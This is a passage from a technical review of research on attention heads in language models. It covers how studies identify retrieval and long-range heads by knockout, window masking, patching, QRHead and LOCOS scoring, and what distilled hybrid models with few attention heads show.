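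Both findings can be true because a head's average gives little information about when the head is needed. Suppose a head needs distant text for 20% of tokens, scattered at random. Nearly every document of 10,000 tokens would then have an average between 19% and 21%. A second head at 5% would rank below the first in every document, but the averages wouldn't show which tokens needed which head. Real tokens aren't independent, so documents would differ somewhat more.

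The score $R_h$ also averages out such changes. A head gets 0.3 if it puts 30% of its weight on the earlier needle at every token, or if it puts 90% there for a third of the tokens and none for the rest.

Donhauser and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B by how often the oracle labelled them local. The rankings from different tasks were highly correlated, even though many of the heads changed label from query to query.

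Whether a head counts as long-range also depends on the window size. A head that switches between local and long-range attention under a 128-token window may always be local under the 8,192-token window of Zhou and colleagues. Their retrieval heads also vary in how widely they attend. For the word "Galápagos" in one passage, it took about 8,000 tokens to cover 90% of a retrieval head's attention weight, while on a needle question two tokens covered 96.6%. Zhou and colleagues therefore fix the list of heads but let the number of tokens each head attends to change with the query.

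### What a fixed list loses

If ten heads each need distant text for a different tenth of the tokens, only one of them needs it for any given token, but a fixed list has to include all ten to cover every token. A list of only five would omit the relevant head for half of the tokens.

Published shares of long-range heads also differ depending on whether the list of heads is fixed or the labels can change with each query. For Llama-3-8B on the same RULER tasks with the same window, the results imply a share of about 30% with a fixed list and about 10% if the labels can change.

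A short list can also leave out heads that matter for tasks that differ from the calibration text. When Zhou and colleagues kept 10% of heads instead of 15%, accuracy on a needle test with many similar needles fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%, but accuracy on maths questions fell from 88.2% to 79.3%. Raising the share to 30% barely improved either score.

In *Learning When Not to Attend Globally*, Luo, Zhang and Yan (2025) trained a switch in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, that chooses between full attention and a local window for each head and token. With a 256-token window, heads used full attention 6.7% of the time, and the model's average performance on six tests didn't fall. But the tests were short, with average inputs of 332 to 2,196 tokens. The share of full attention also depends on the penalty for using it. With a 128-token window, cutting the penalty to a third raised the share from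 11.6% to 53.5% with little change in accuracy.

Heads differed greatly in how often they used full attention. One head in layer 5 used it for almost every token on all six tests, much like the heads in Llama-2 that copied something in every needle test. A head in layer 12 used it about once every 2 tokens when summarising news but once every 525 tokens on common-sense questions, perhaps because it has more than one function. A head in layer 3 used it on average at most once every 269 tokens on any test, and less than once every 29,000 on programming problems. Permanently labelling each head as long-range or not would suit the first head and do little harm for the third, but either label would be wrong for the second on some tasks.

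The strongest test of whether long-range attention should be fixed by head or vary by token comes from models trained from scratch. *LoGo* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models in which half of the attention covered the whole text and the rest covered 128 tokens. One model gave full attention to a fixed half of the heads. Another learned which half of the tokens should get it in each layer, and applied that choice to every head in the layer. After training on longer texts, the fixed-head model averaged 47.6 on RULER's needle tasks at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, while the model that selected tokens averaged 65.4. On recall from shorter texts they were about equal, at 57.8 and 57.7 respectively.

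Choosing by token accounts for only part of the 18-point gap. Other parts of the second model's design probably helped, since it also beat a model with full attention everywhere, which scored 58.1. A model with full attention in a fixed half of the layers scored 58.5, which suggests that splitting the heads within every layer was a particularly poor fixed choice.

Fixed lists do save memory. If the label can change with each query, the model has to keep the full record, because a head that is local for one token may attend to distant text for the next. The methods of Donhauser and colleagues and Pan and colleagues therefore save computation but not memory.

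## Removing heads one at a time and keeping only the best

Removing a head and restricting it to a local window can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the head matters, especially when retrieval takes two steps, one involving nearby tokens and one involving distant tokens.

### Two heads for one lookup

Bick and colleagues showed that a gather head and an aggregate head work together on multiple-choice questions, and found that the same pair does so in a simpler task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of random entries, one per line, such as "present:50", "institute:0" and "scallops:84", and asked for the value of one key. Because the entries are random, the model can't have learned the answer in training.

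The lookup starts at the line break after "scallops:84", where a gather head attends to the few tokens of that line and mixes them into the line break's vector, so that a single token holds the whole pair. The same happens at every other line break. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer compares its query with the keys at the line breaks, puts most of its weight on the one that matches "scallops", and retrieves the 84.

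Bick and colleagues tested the complete model on 55 list lengths, with 1,000 lists for each. On lists of 20 pairs, accuracy was 85.6% with every head, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. Removing the aggregate head hurt accuracy more as the lists grew. Both drops in accuracy are much smaller than in the pruned model, where removing either head reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. The complete model has other heads that do similar work, including a second strong aggregate head in the same layer.

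How important a head appears also depends on small details of the prompt. When the prompt ended in "is", knocking out single heads had clear effects with lists of only 20 to 30 pairs. If a space followed "is", similar effects appeared only with much longer lists. Bick and colleagues suggest that the extra space spreads the work over more heads.

They then removed heads one at a time, ranked them by the effect on these lists, and removed the top ones together. Without the top 20 of its 1,024 heads, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.1% to 38.1% on MMLU and from 27.3% to 9.4% on GSM8K. Its average on tests of stored knowledge fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%. The comparison didn't include removing random heads as a control, but the knowledge tests partly make up for this, since general damage to the model would have lowered those scores too.

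Restoring heads complements removing them. Bick and colleagues replaced every attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B with a recurrent layer, training each separately to imitate the one it replaced. The new model scored 33% on MMLU, down from the original's 67%, though it kept most of the original's performance on knowledge tests. Restoring the aggregate head alone raised the MMLU score to 44%, and also restoring the second aggregate head raised it to 50%. Restoring a whole layer elsewhere mostly made little difference or lowered the score.

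### Needing a head and needing distance

A gather head reads only its own line, which is usually fewer than ten tokens long. Zeroing the head can ruin the lookup, but restricting it to the 256 most recent tokens hides nothing it uses. The table shows the results that the definitions of the two tests imply for each head, assuming no other head can take over.

| Head | Zero the head | Restrict it to 256 recent tokens |
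|---|---|---|
| Gather head | Lookup fails | Lookup works |
| Aggregate head, pair 5,000 tokens back | Lookup fails | Lookup fails |
| Aggregate head, pair 100 tokens back | Lookup fails | Lookup works |

Knockouts find the heads that retrieval depends on, whereas window masking finds those that need to attend to distant tokens. This is an inference from how the heads work, and Bick and colleagues tested only part of it. In the pruned model, they restricted the gather head to attending within each answer option and the aggregate head to the token at the end of each option, and MMLU accuracy didn't change. The gather head therefore worked using only nearby tokens, though the prompts were short.

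The third row of the table matters for interpreting the key-value test. A list of 20 pairs takes up about 120 tokens, so it fits inside a 256-token window. A head that ranks high on such lists is important for retrieval, but the ranking is no evidence that the head can work over thousands of tokens or that it would perform worse if limited to a local window.

The distinction also affects memory use, because keeping full attention for every head whose removal hurts performance means storing the whole context for gather heads, which may need only the last few tokens.

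Bick and colleagues came closer to isolating the second step in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers. They disabled nine attention heads only at the last token of the prompt, so they could still gather information at earlier tokens. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. The model must have needed information that those heads brought to the last token, although in a multiple-choice question that information was probably nearby.

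### Heads that make retrieval worse

Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that removing a head can help a great deal, whereas researchers who rank heads by knockout usually assume that it either hurts or does nothing. They used LongChat-7B, a version of Llama with a context window extended to 32,000 tokens, and asked it for numbers of up to five digits from named lines in a long text. The model was right 98% of the time at 9,000 tokens but only 32% at 31,000, so there was plenty of room to improve.

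Removing one head at a time changed accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more in either direction. Removing a head in the model's second layer helped most, and removing one in the fourteenth hurt most.

Some of these changes could be noise. Lee and colleagues' reported accuracies for this test on LongChat-7B are all multiples of two points, which suggests 50 questions at each length. A 20-point change would then be only ten questions, and with 1,024 heads a few changes of that size could occur by chance. But the same heads tended to help or hurt at both medium and long text lengths, which chance wouldn't explain.

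The effects also added up when Lee and colleagues adjusted many heads together. Multiplying the outputs of the harmful heads by 0.9 raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32% to 56%, while doing the same to the helpful heads lowered it sharply. Weakening the harmful heads worked better when the helpful ones were also strengthened. In the most harmful head, one of its 128 output numbers accounted for most of the damage.

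One wrong answer suggests how a head can do harm. The correct number was 24819, but the model wrote 24856. At the fourth digit, the correct digit, 1, had a high logit, so the model had retrieved the right number to some extent, but other heads raised the logit of 5 above it.

A score that ignores whether a change improves or worsens the answer would treat harmful and helpful heads alike. DuoAttention's loss penalises any departure from the full model's hidden states, even when it would improve the answer. If a harmful head attends to distant text, its gate should therefore stay open, and it would count as a retrieval head. Ranking heads by how much accuracy falls when each is removed would put the same head last, below heads that do nothing.

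Lee and colleagues also trained one scale factor for each head on 50 invented examples. Accuracy at 31,000 tokens rose from 32% to 80%, and MMLU scores barely changed. However, scale factors trained on RULER's word-counting tasks didn't work well on its variable-tracking task, so whether a head helps or hurts depends partly on what the model has to find.

### Keeping ten heads out of 512

If a small set of heads does most of the retrieval, a model might need full attention only in those heads. Bick, Xing and Gu tested this in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, using Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers of 32 query heads each. They zeroed one head at a time and ranked the heads by how far accuracy fell on key-value lists. They then kept the top $k$ heads unchanged and replaced the rest with recurrent units.

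At each token, a recurrent unit combines its fixed-size state with the new input:

$$\text{state}_t = A_t\,\text{state}_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, and the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ determine how much of the old state remains and what the input adds. The unit computes its output from the new state and $x_t$, so it can use distant text only to the extent that the state has preserved it.

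Bick and colleagues first trained the new units to reproduce the outputs of the original layers, then trained the whole student model to match the original model's next-token predictions. For the Llama student, they repeated this last stage with the larger Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher. Training used 12 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048.

They tested students with different numbers of attention heads on five tasks that depend on retrieval. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in SWDE, it extracts facts from web pages. The last column shows the student's average over the five tasks divided by the original model's average.

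| Attention heads kept | LAMBADA | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Key-value lists | Share of original average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.7 | 39.2 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 49.2% |
| 5 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 66.0 | 90.0 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 99.0 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 55.0 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 72.5 | 99.3 | 95.8% |
| 40 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 71.1 | 99.4 | 95.4% |
| All 512, retrained | 56.0 | 45.0 | 35.8 | 75.3 | 99.4 | 98.2% |
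| Original model | 60.1 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 78.6 | 99.3 | 100% |

Keeping ten heads, or 2% of the total, raised the student's average score from 49% of the original model's to 95%. A student based on Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 52.1% to 96.4% when it kept ten of its 336 heads. On knowledge tests, the students scored close to the original models even with no attention heads.

Including the key-value lists inflates this recovery, because Bick and colleagues used that task to choose the heads. Without it, the Llama student's average rises from 66% to 93% of the original model's. Most of the remaining gain comes from SWDE, while MMLU rises by only 2.9 points.

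The number ten is also arbitrary. When Bick and colleagues zeroed single heads in the original model, accuracy on the ranking test was 6.1% without the top-ranked head, 15.0% without the tenth and 18.1% without the fortieth. The last two differ by only about three points. They don't give the intact model's accuracy on this version of the test, so the size of each drop is unknown.

The choice of heads mattered. Bick and colleagues compared the student that kept the ten selected heads with students that kept full attention in every head of a few evenly spaced layers. Students with three such layers, or 96 heads, scored between 82.1% and 95.5% of the original's average, depending on which layers they kept. Those with four layers, or 128 heads, scored between 89.3% and 98.3%. The ten selected heads therefore did about as well as the best set of 96. These comparisons don't include ten randomly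 chosen heads, which would test the ranking most directly.

The student keeps about 2% of Llama-3.2-1B's query heads, but it stores about 8% as many keys and values for past tokens. Llama-3.2-1B has only 128 KV heads because four query heads share each one, while the student stores separate keys and values for each of its ten query heads. The student also stores the fixed-size states of its recurrent units.

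### Why the original model may need more than ten

The result shows that training can produce a student that works well with ten attention heads, but not that the original model uses only ten. The recurrent units can't initially do the work of the heads they replace, and training then changes almost everything around the ten heads to compensate. Like the restricted models of 2019, the student shows what a model can learn to do without when its weights can adapt. Testing the original would require restricting or removing the other 502 heads without retraining, which would probably do far more damage.

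The student with no attention heads scored 39.2 on MMLU, only 6.8 points below the original. Removing just 20 heads from Llama-3.2-3B without retraining lowered its MMLU score from 60.3 to 32.2. The two models differ in size, but retraining evidently lets recurrent units learn much of what multiple-choice questions require.

Bick and colleagues also zeroed heads one at a time in the finished student with 20 attention heads, and the results suggest that retrieval had partly moved to the recurrent units. Accuracy on key-value lists was below 70% after zeroing any one of only 11 of the 20 attention heads. The same was true of five of the 492 recurrent units. Zeroing one of these units, in layer 9, left accuracy at 1.6%, so the student depended on it about as much as on its most important attention heads.

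Shrinking the recurrent states is another way to measure how much they contribute. With 20 attention heads kept, reducing the state size from 64 to 8 lowered accuracy on key-value lists from 99.3% to 90.0%, and reducing it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%. If the attention heads did all the retrieval, the size of the states would hardly matter for this task.

Bick and colleagues didn't establish how well ten heads work over long distances. They trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and ranked the heads using key-value lists. Some of the ten may be gather heads, which could work just as well with a local window. They also note that they tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and that retrieval in several steps may depend on heads that key-value lists don't reveal.

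### Choosing heads by patching

Tan and colleagues at Alibaba applied a similar idea to much longer texts in their model HydraHead. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 query heads, and replaced full attention with linear attention in some of the heads. Linear attention is also recurrent. It adds up products of keys and values in a matrix of fixed size, and the model uses the query to read from that matrix instead of from stored tokens.

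Tan and colleagues ranked heads with the patched knockout described earlier, which replaces a head's output with its output on a prompt containing a different hidden number. Because they froze all later attention outputs, this score measures only the head's direct contribution to the answer. A gather head would score zero, since its information reaches the answer only through a later head. They therefore added a second step, called path patching, in which they changed only what an earlier head sends to the heads that had already scored well and measured how much worse the answer got. After about two rounds, they found no further heads that mattered.

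For each head $h$, they take the larger of the two effects and multiply it by a measure of consistency:

$$s_h = \max(\text{direct effect}_h,\ \text{effect through later heads}_h) \cdot \kappa_h$$

Here $\kappa_h$ is the share of five needle tests on which the head's effect is at least 0.01. Each test used eight pairs of 4,000-token prompts. About six pairs were enough for a stable ranking, which had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from 32 pairs. Tan and colleagues then combined this score with a similar one for general ability, weighting the two equally.

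On the retrieval tests, 29 of the 448 heads (6.5%) had an average effect of at least 0.01, while 407 had an effect below 0.005. Important heads were scattered across many layers, usually alongside heads that hardly mattered. When Tan and colleagues removed the most important 1% or so of heads (four or five), accuracy on needle tests fell from nearly perfect to a small fraction. Removing the same number of heads at random left accuracy nearly perfect.

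Removing four or five heads is thus enough to break retrieval, but this is little evidence of how many heads are enough to keep it working, because retrieval may also depend on other heads. To find that number, Tan and colleagues had to build hybrids with different numbers of heads and retrain each one.

The table shows the results after training on about 2.3 billion tokens. The needle scores are averages over three tests with one kind of needle, and the reasoning score is an average over MMLU, GSM8K, a programming test and a set of hard reasoning problems.

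| Full-attention heads | How chosen | Needles, 16K–32K tokens | Needles, 64K–256K tokens | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (3:1) | Random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| 112 (3:1) | Same four positions in each layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 28.7 |
| 112 (3:1) | Top-ranked | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |
| 56 (7:1) | Top-ranked | 81.4 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| 56 (7:1) | Top-ranked, at least one per layer | 88.7 | 81.0 | 29.5 |
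| About 45 (9:1) | Top-ranked | 89.1 | 60.6 | 26.0 |
| About 45 (9:1) | Top-ranked, at least one per layer | 90.1 | 72.7 | 28.9 |

The first three rows include a control with random heads, which the Llama study lacks. With 112 heads in each case, choosing them by rank instead of at random raised the score on the longest texts from 33.0 to 81.7.

With seven linear heads for each full-attention head, HydraHead did about as well on long texts as a hybrid that kept full attention in a quarter of its layers. They averaged 54.3 and 55.6, respectively, over all the needle tests from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens. HydraHead was much better at reasoning, scoring 29.5 compared with 19.8. But the two hybrids also used different kinds of linear attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing heads rather than layers. A layer hybrid with the same kind of linear attention as HydraHead scored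 only 7.0 on the longest needle tests.

All these hybrids performed much worse than the original Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 54.0 on the reasoning tests. But a version of HydraHead trained on 15 billion tokens of carefully filtered text reached 50.6. On needle tests with several keys at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it averaged 93.4, compared with 37.1 for the version with less training. The number of full-attention heads a hybrid seems to need therefore depends heavily on how well the rest of the model has been trained to work without them.

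Tan and colleagues note that performance had already dropped noticeably with 10% of heads kept, even though only 6.5% had looked critical for retrieval. They suggest that the ranking may be incomplete, or that their training can't yet preserve the model's abilities with so little full attention. Backup heads that take over after a knockout could make some important heads look dispensable. The combined ranking may also leave out some of the 29 retrieval heads, because half of its weight is on general ability.

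Individual scores also don't identify the best set of heads. Requiring at least one full-attention head per layer replaces some higher-ranked heads with lower-ranked ones, yet at 7:1 it raised the score on the longest texts by 23 points. Some of that gain may be chance, since the unconstrained 7:1 hybrid did worse than the unconstrained 9:1 hybrid despite having more full-attention heads. But the constraint improved every score in the table at both ratios. Apparently, a head with little measurable effect in the original model can be worth keeping if the rest of its layer loses full attention.

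## Heads that retrieve meaning rather than exact words

The knockout and patching studies in the last section mostly ranked heads on exact lookups, where the model must repeat a number from the text. Questions about real documents often need answers worded differently from the text. Two newer methods are meant to find heads that help with such answers. QRHead measures a head's attention from the question to the relevant passage, while LOCOS measures how much a head's output raises the logit of the right answer.

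### Why copying scores miss these heads

Suppose a document says "The museum shuts at noon on Mondays" and a user asks when it closes. A head might put 90% of its attention on "noon" while the model answers "12 p.m." The head's copying score is zero because the words don't match.

The score can miss a head even when the model copies word for word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of heads that copy text in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token induction heads attend to the next token to copy. Concept induction heads attend to the end of the next word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window" and a concept head attends to "ane". The model then writes "window", so the concept head gets no credit for that token.

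After mean ablation of its top token heads, Llama-2-7B couldn't copy random tokens but could still translate a list of words. Ablating its top concept heads instead impaired translation and finding synonyms, but the model still copied normally. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and had the model copy a sentence, it wrote "my comments on his lines" instead of "my comments to his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". The word lists had only ten entries, so these results don't show whether either kind of head works over long distances.

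Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, used needles in one language and answers in another, so that exact matching would usually fail. A second language model linked each answer token to the needle tokens with the same meaning, and a head got credit if the token it attended to most was one of these. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the top 15 heads for English answers were also in the top 15 by exact copying, though the two top-100 lists shared 63 heads. Human annotators disagreed with about a third of the links checked on Chinese answers.

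Removing 25 of these cross-language heads hurt performance more than removing 25 copying heads, even on exam questions with no change of language. Qwen2.5-7B's average score over five languages fell from 36.6% to 17.9% without the cross-language heads, to 28.8% without the copying heads and to 36.1% without random heads. Some of this loss may have little to do with retrieval, because the model also wrote less coherently in the required language.

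### QRHead: attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, leave the answer out of the score. They give the model a set of passages followed by a question, and measure each head's attention at the question's tokens. With $q$ for those tokens, $D^*$ for the relevant passages and $A_h(t,j)$ for the weight that head $h$ puts on token $j$ from token $t$, the score is

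$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q}\ \sum_{d \in D^*}\ \sum_{j \in d} A_h(t,j)$$

If half of the question's tokens put 40% of their weight on the relevant passage and the other half put none there, the head scores 0.2. A head's final score is its average over a set of examples, and the highest-scoring heads are the QRHeads. The method needs labels for the relevant passages but not the correct answers.

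Zhang and colleagues needed only a small set of realistic examples to find these heads. They used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, for long-document tasks, and 128 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, for ranking search results. When they repeated the process with three separate samples of 128 questions, any two of the resulting lists of 64 heads had 51 to 53 heads in common.

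In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 QRHeads and the top 32 copying heads shared eight heads. Two random sets of 32 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about one, so the two scores agree to some extent. The top 64 lists shared 32 heads, which suggests the methods often pick the same heads but rank them differently.

Masking the top 32 QRHeads made Llama-3.1-8B fail almost completely on needle tests, while masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage. This is surprising because the copying heads were identified using needle tests and the QRHeads using chat histories. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 16 QRHeads also did more damage than masking 16 copying heads, but the gap was smaller with 32 heads masked. The QRHead ranking may therefore put the most important heads nearer the top without finding a wholly different set.

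### Ranking passages by attention

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads as a search tool. They put all candidate passages into one prompt, added the question, and ranked the passages by the average attention they received from 16 QRHeads (32 in the 70-billion-parameter model). As Wang and colleagues did with attention mass, they subtracted each passage's score for an uninformative question, in this case "N/A".

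On BEIR, a collection of search tests from many fields, QRHeads reordered the 200 passages that a keyword search had ranked highest. The nDCG@10 score is highest when the most relevant passages fill the top ten places. With Llama-3.1-8B, QRHeads raised the average score from 38.4 for keyword search to 49.7. Using attention from all heads gave 48.5, so selecting heads added only 1.2 points. With Llama-3.1-70B, QRHeads scored 50.1, slightly below the 51.9 of a method that had the model compare passages in over 200 separate calls.

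Selecting heads helped more when the passages were in random order, which removed any clues from their position. The table shows these results and the share of relevant chat passages each method found in LongMemEval.

| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, chat recall | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, chat recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
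| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| Copying score, needle tests | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QRscore, needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| QRscore, realistic questions | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

The heads in the third and fourth rows were chosen with the same kind of test, so the difference between the rows comes from the scoring rule. On BEIR, the scoring rule accounts for most of the advantage over copying heads in both models, and realistic examples add less. In Llama's chat recall, realistic examples account for about half of the gain.

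These rankings show that a QRHead's attention is a good guide to relevant text, but not that the model uses that text well. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on following a path through a long list of links. Accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. At most steps, the QRHeads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, although their attention to it had dropped sharply.

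Ye and colleagues then increased every head's attention to the tokens that the QRHeads attended to most. At 16,000 tokens, this raised accuracy on whole paths from 19% to 33%, but only to 20% when they used random heads to select the tokens. The QRHeads' attention therefore contained useful information that the unmodified model did not use.

### LOCOS: what a head writes

Gema and colleagues introduced Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) in July 2026. It also accounts for what attention weights leave out, namely the effect of each token's value, $v_j$, and of the head's output matrix, $W_O$, which carries the value into the residual stream. At the end of the network, the model compares the residual stream with a stored vector for each possible next token, and a closer match gives that token a higher logit.

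For the correct answer token $y$, with stored vector $u_y$, the contribution that a head draws from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight. A head with a large $\alpha_j$ still contributes nothing if its output is at right angles to $u_y$. The contribution is negative if the output pushes the answer's logit down.

LOCOS adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts what a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text contributes on average. With $\mathcal{N}$ for the needle's positions and $T$ for the number of tokens the head can read,

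$$S = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}} \phi_j - \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{T - |\mathcal{N}|} \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{N}} \phi_j$$

averaged over all correct answer tokens. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. An average 12-token stretch outside the needle therefore contributes 0.23, and the head scores about 4.5. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer equally from every part of the text, for instance because it is a common word.

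### Knocking out the LOCOS heads

The experiments use NoLiMa (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), a needle test whose questions share almost no words with their needles. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with the city.

However, the answer, "Yuki", does appear in the needle, so a head can copy the name once the model has found the right sentence. NoLiMa therefore tests a model's ability to find evidence by meaning more than its ability to rephrase that evidence. The answer's short length may also explain part of the very low copying scores on this test, because Wu and colleagues' formula divides by the needle's length. A head that copied a one-token name from a 12-token needle would score only 0.08.

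Gema and colleagues ranked heads on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and tested the rankings on 800 separate examples. They call their knockout mean ablation, but it replaces a head's query, rather than its output, with an average, so the head still passes on a mixture of values from the text.

ROUGE-L scores an answer's overlap with the right answer from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads and 0.321 without the top five LOCOS heads. Without the top 50, about 4% of its heads, it scored 0.000. Removing the top 50 copying heads instead gave a score of 0.292 when the heads were identified with ordinary needle tests and 0.337 when they were identified with NoLiMa. Removing random heads gave scores between 0.358 and 0.402. Removing the top 50 LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

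LOCOS differs from the method for finding copying heads in two ways. It counts all attention to the needle, and it also takes into account what the head writes. A version that uses $\alpha_j$ in place of $\phi_j$ isolates the effect of the second difference. The table gives ROUGE-L for three of the models after removing the same number of heads.

| Model | Heads removed | LOCOS | Attention-only version |
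|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

In Qwen3-8B, the attention-only version accounts for about half of the improvement over the strongest copying score, and adding what the head writes accounts for the rest. That addition made results worse in Gemma-3-27B and made little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues reasonably conclude that including what the head writes makes the method more reliable across models, since LOCOS eventually did severe damage in all six. They didn't test QRHead, so it is unclear whether QRHead or LOCOS would find the more damaging heads.

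### Controls for general damage

A score of zero could mean that the model had stopped producing sensible text. Gema and colleagues therefore tested remembered facts, such as which country Paris belongs to, and sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed near its original level when they removed the LOCOS heads. A sum also requires reading two numbers from a few tokens back, so the model can evidently still read some information from its prompt without these heads. These prompts are all short, though, so the tests don't rule out damage that appears only with long inputs.

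Another concern is that the test is circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the right answer's logit, so removing them should lower it almost by definition. As a check, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer mainly from outside the needle, and ROUGE-L barely changed. But a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit, and removing such a head could improve the model's answers. The control would be stronger if it included only heads that support the answer.

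Longer tasks provide a separate check, because Gema and colleagues didn't use them to choose heads. Removing the 50 LOCOS heads cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. Results for other models were mixed. On MuSiQue, removing copying heads hurt both Gemma models and OLMo more than removing LOCOS heads did.

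### Where a head looks and what it writes

QRHead measures attention while the model processes the question, whereas LOCOS measures it while the model generates the answer. They also count different things. The table shows the scores their definitions imply for three kinds of head.

| What the head does | QRHead | LOCOS |
|---|---|---|
| Attends from the question to the evidence and passes information to later heads | High | Low |
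| Attends to the evidence only while the model answers, and raises the answer's logit | Low | High |
| Attends to the evidence throughout but writes nothing that affects the answer | High | Near zero |

The first kind scores low on LOCOS because $\phi_j$ measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, not its indirect effect through later layers. QRHead can't distinguish such a head from the third kind, which does nothing useful for the answer.

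The two methods find heads at different depths. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, Ye and colleagues report QRHeads in layers 17 to 20, while the ten KV heads with the highest LOCOS scores are in layers 29 to 34. A plausible explanation is that the middle layers find the relevant passage and the late layers use it to produce an answer. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly places instruction-following in middle layers and answer retrieval in later ones.

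Part of the difference could come from a bias in LOCOS towards heads close to the output. Gema and colleagues checked this by patching single heads, which also captures effects that pass through later layers. The top ten heads by patching in Qwen3-8B were again mostly in late layers, but only two were also in the LOCOS top ten. The LOCOS list is therefore better evidence about the heads as a group than about any single head.

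### What a window test would add

Neither method restricts a head to a local window. LOCOS comes closer to measuring long-range reading because its score depends on what a head takes directly from the needle. But the LOCOS knockout also disrupts the head's reading of nearby tokens, which could partly explain the fall to zero in Qwen3-8B.

Applying the window mask to the same 50 heads would separate the two effects. If ROUGE-L still fell to about zero, that would mean the model depends on these heads' access to distant text. If it stayed near 0.4, either the knockout's damage came mostly from losing the heads' reading of nearby text, or other heads supplied the distant information. The needle would have to be outside the window, which isn't guaranteed in the shortest NoLiMa texts. A needle placed 90% of the way through 1,000 tokens is only about 100 tokens from the end.

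The same test could show whether the middle and late heads work in sequence. If QRHeads move the fact to the question's tokens and late heads read it from there, masking distant text for the QRHeads should make the model answer incorrectly. The same mask on the late heads should have little effect, because the question is nearby.

A reverse test would keep full attention only in the selected heads and restrict the rest. Gema and colleagues suggest a similar approach to save memory. It would keep full records for the top ten of Qwen3-8B's 288 KV heads and, as one option, use a shortened window for the others. They haven't tried it, and they warn that relying on LOCOS alone could discard text that middle-layer heads need.

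## Whether different models and detectors give the same heads

QRHead and LOCOS find their top heads at different depths of the same model, so a list of important heads depends partly on the detector. Bayram used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to test how much the list depends on the detector and how much on the model.

### Four models on the same needles

Models split text into tokens differently, so a 4,096-token needle test contains different text for each model. Bayram so wrote each test as plain text and kept only those that fit the length limits of all four models. This gave every model the same book passages, passphrases and needle positions. The table shows how many heads passed the 0.1 threshold and how much that number varied across three random draws of the tests.

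| Model | Query heads | Heads that passed | Share | Range over three draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 42 | 4.1% | 33–42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 47 | 4.6% | 47–50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 59 | 7.5% | 58–63 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 87 | 8.5% | 81–87 |

The share in OLMo-2 is twice that in Llama-2 on the same text, and the gap is much larger than the variation between draws. The models differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, and four models are too few to tell which of these causes the gap.

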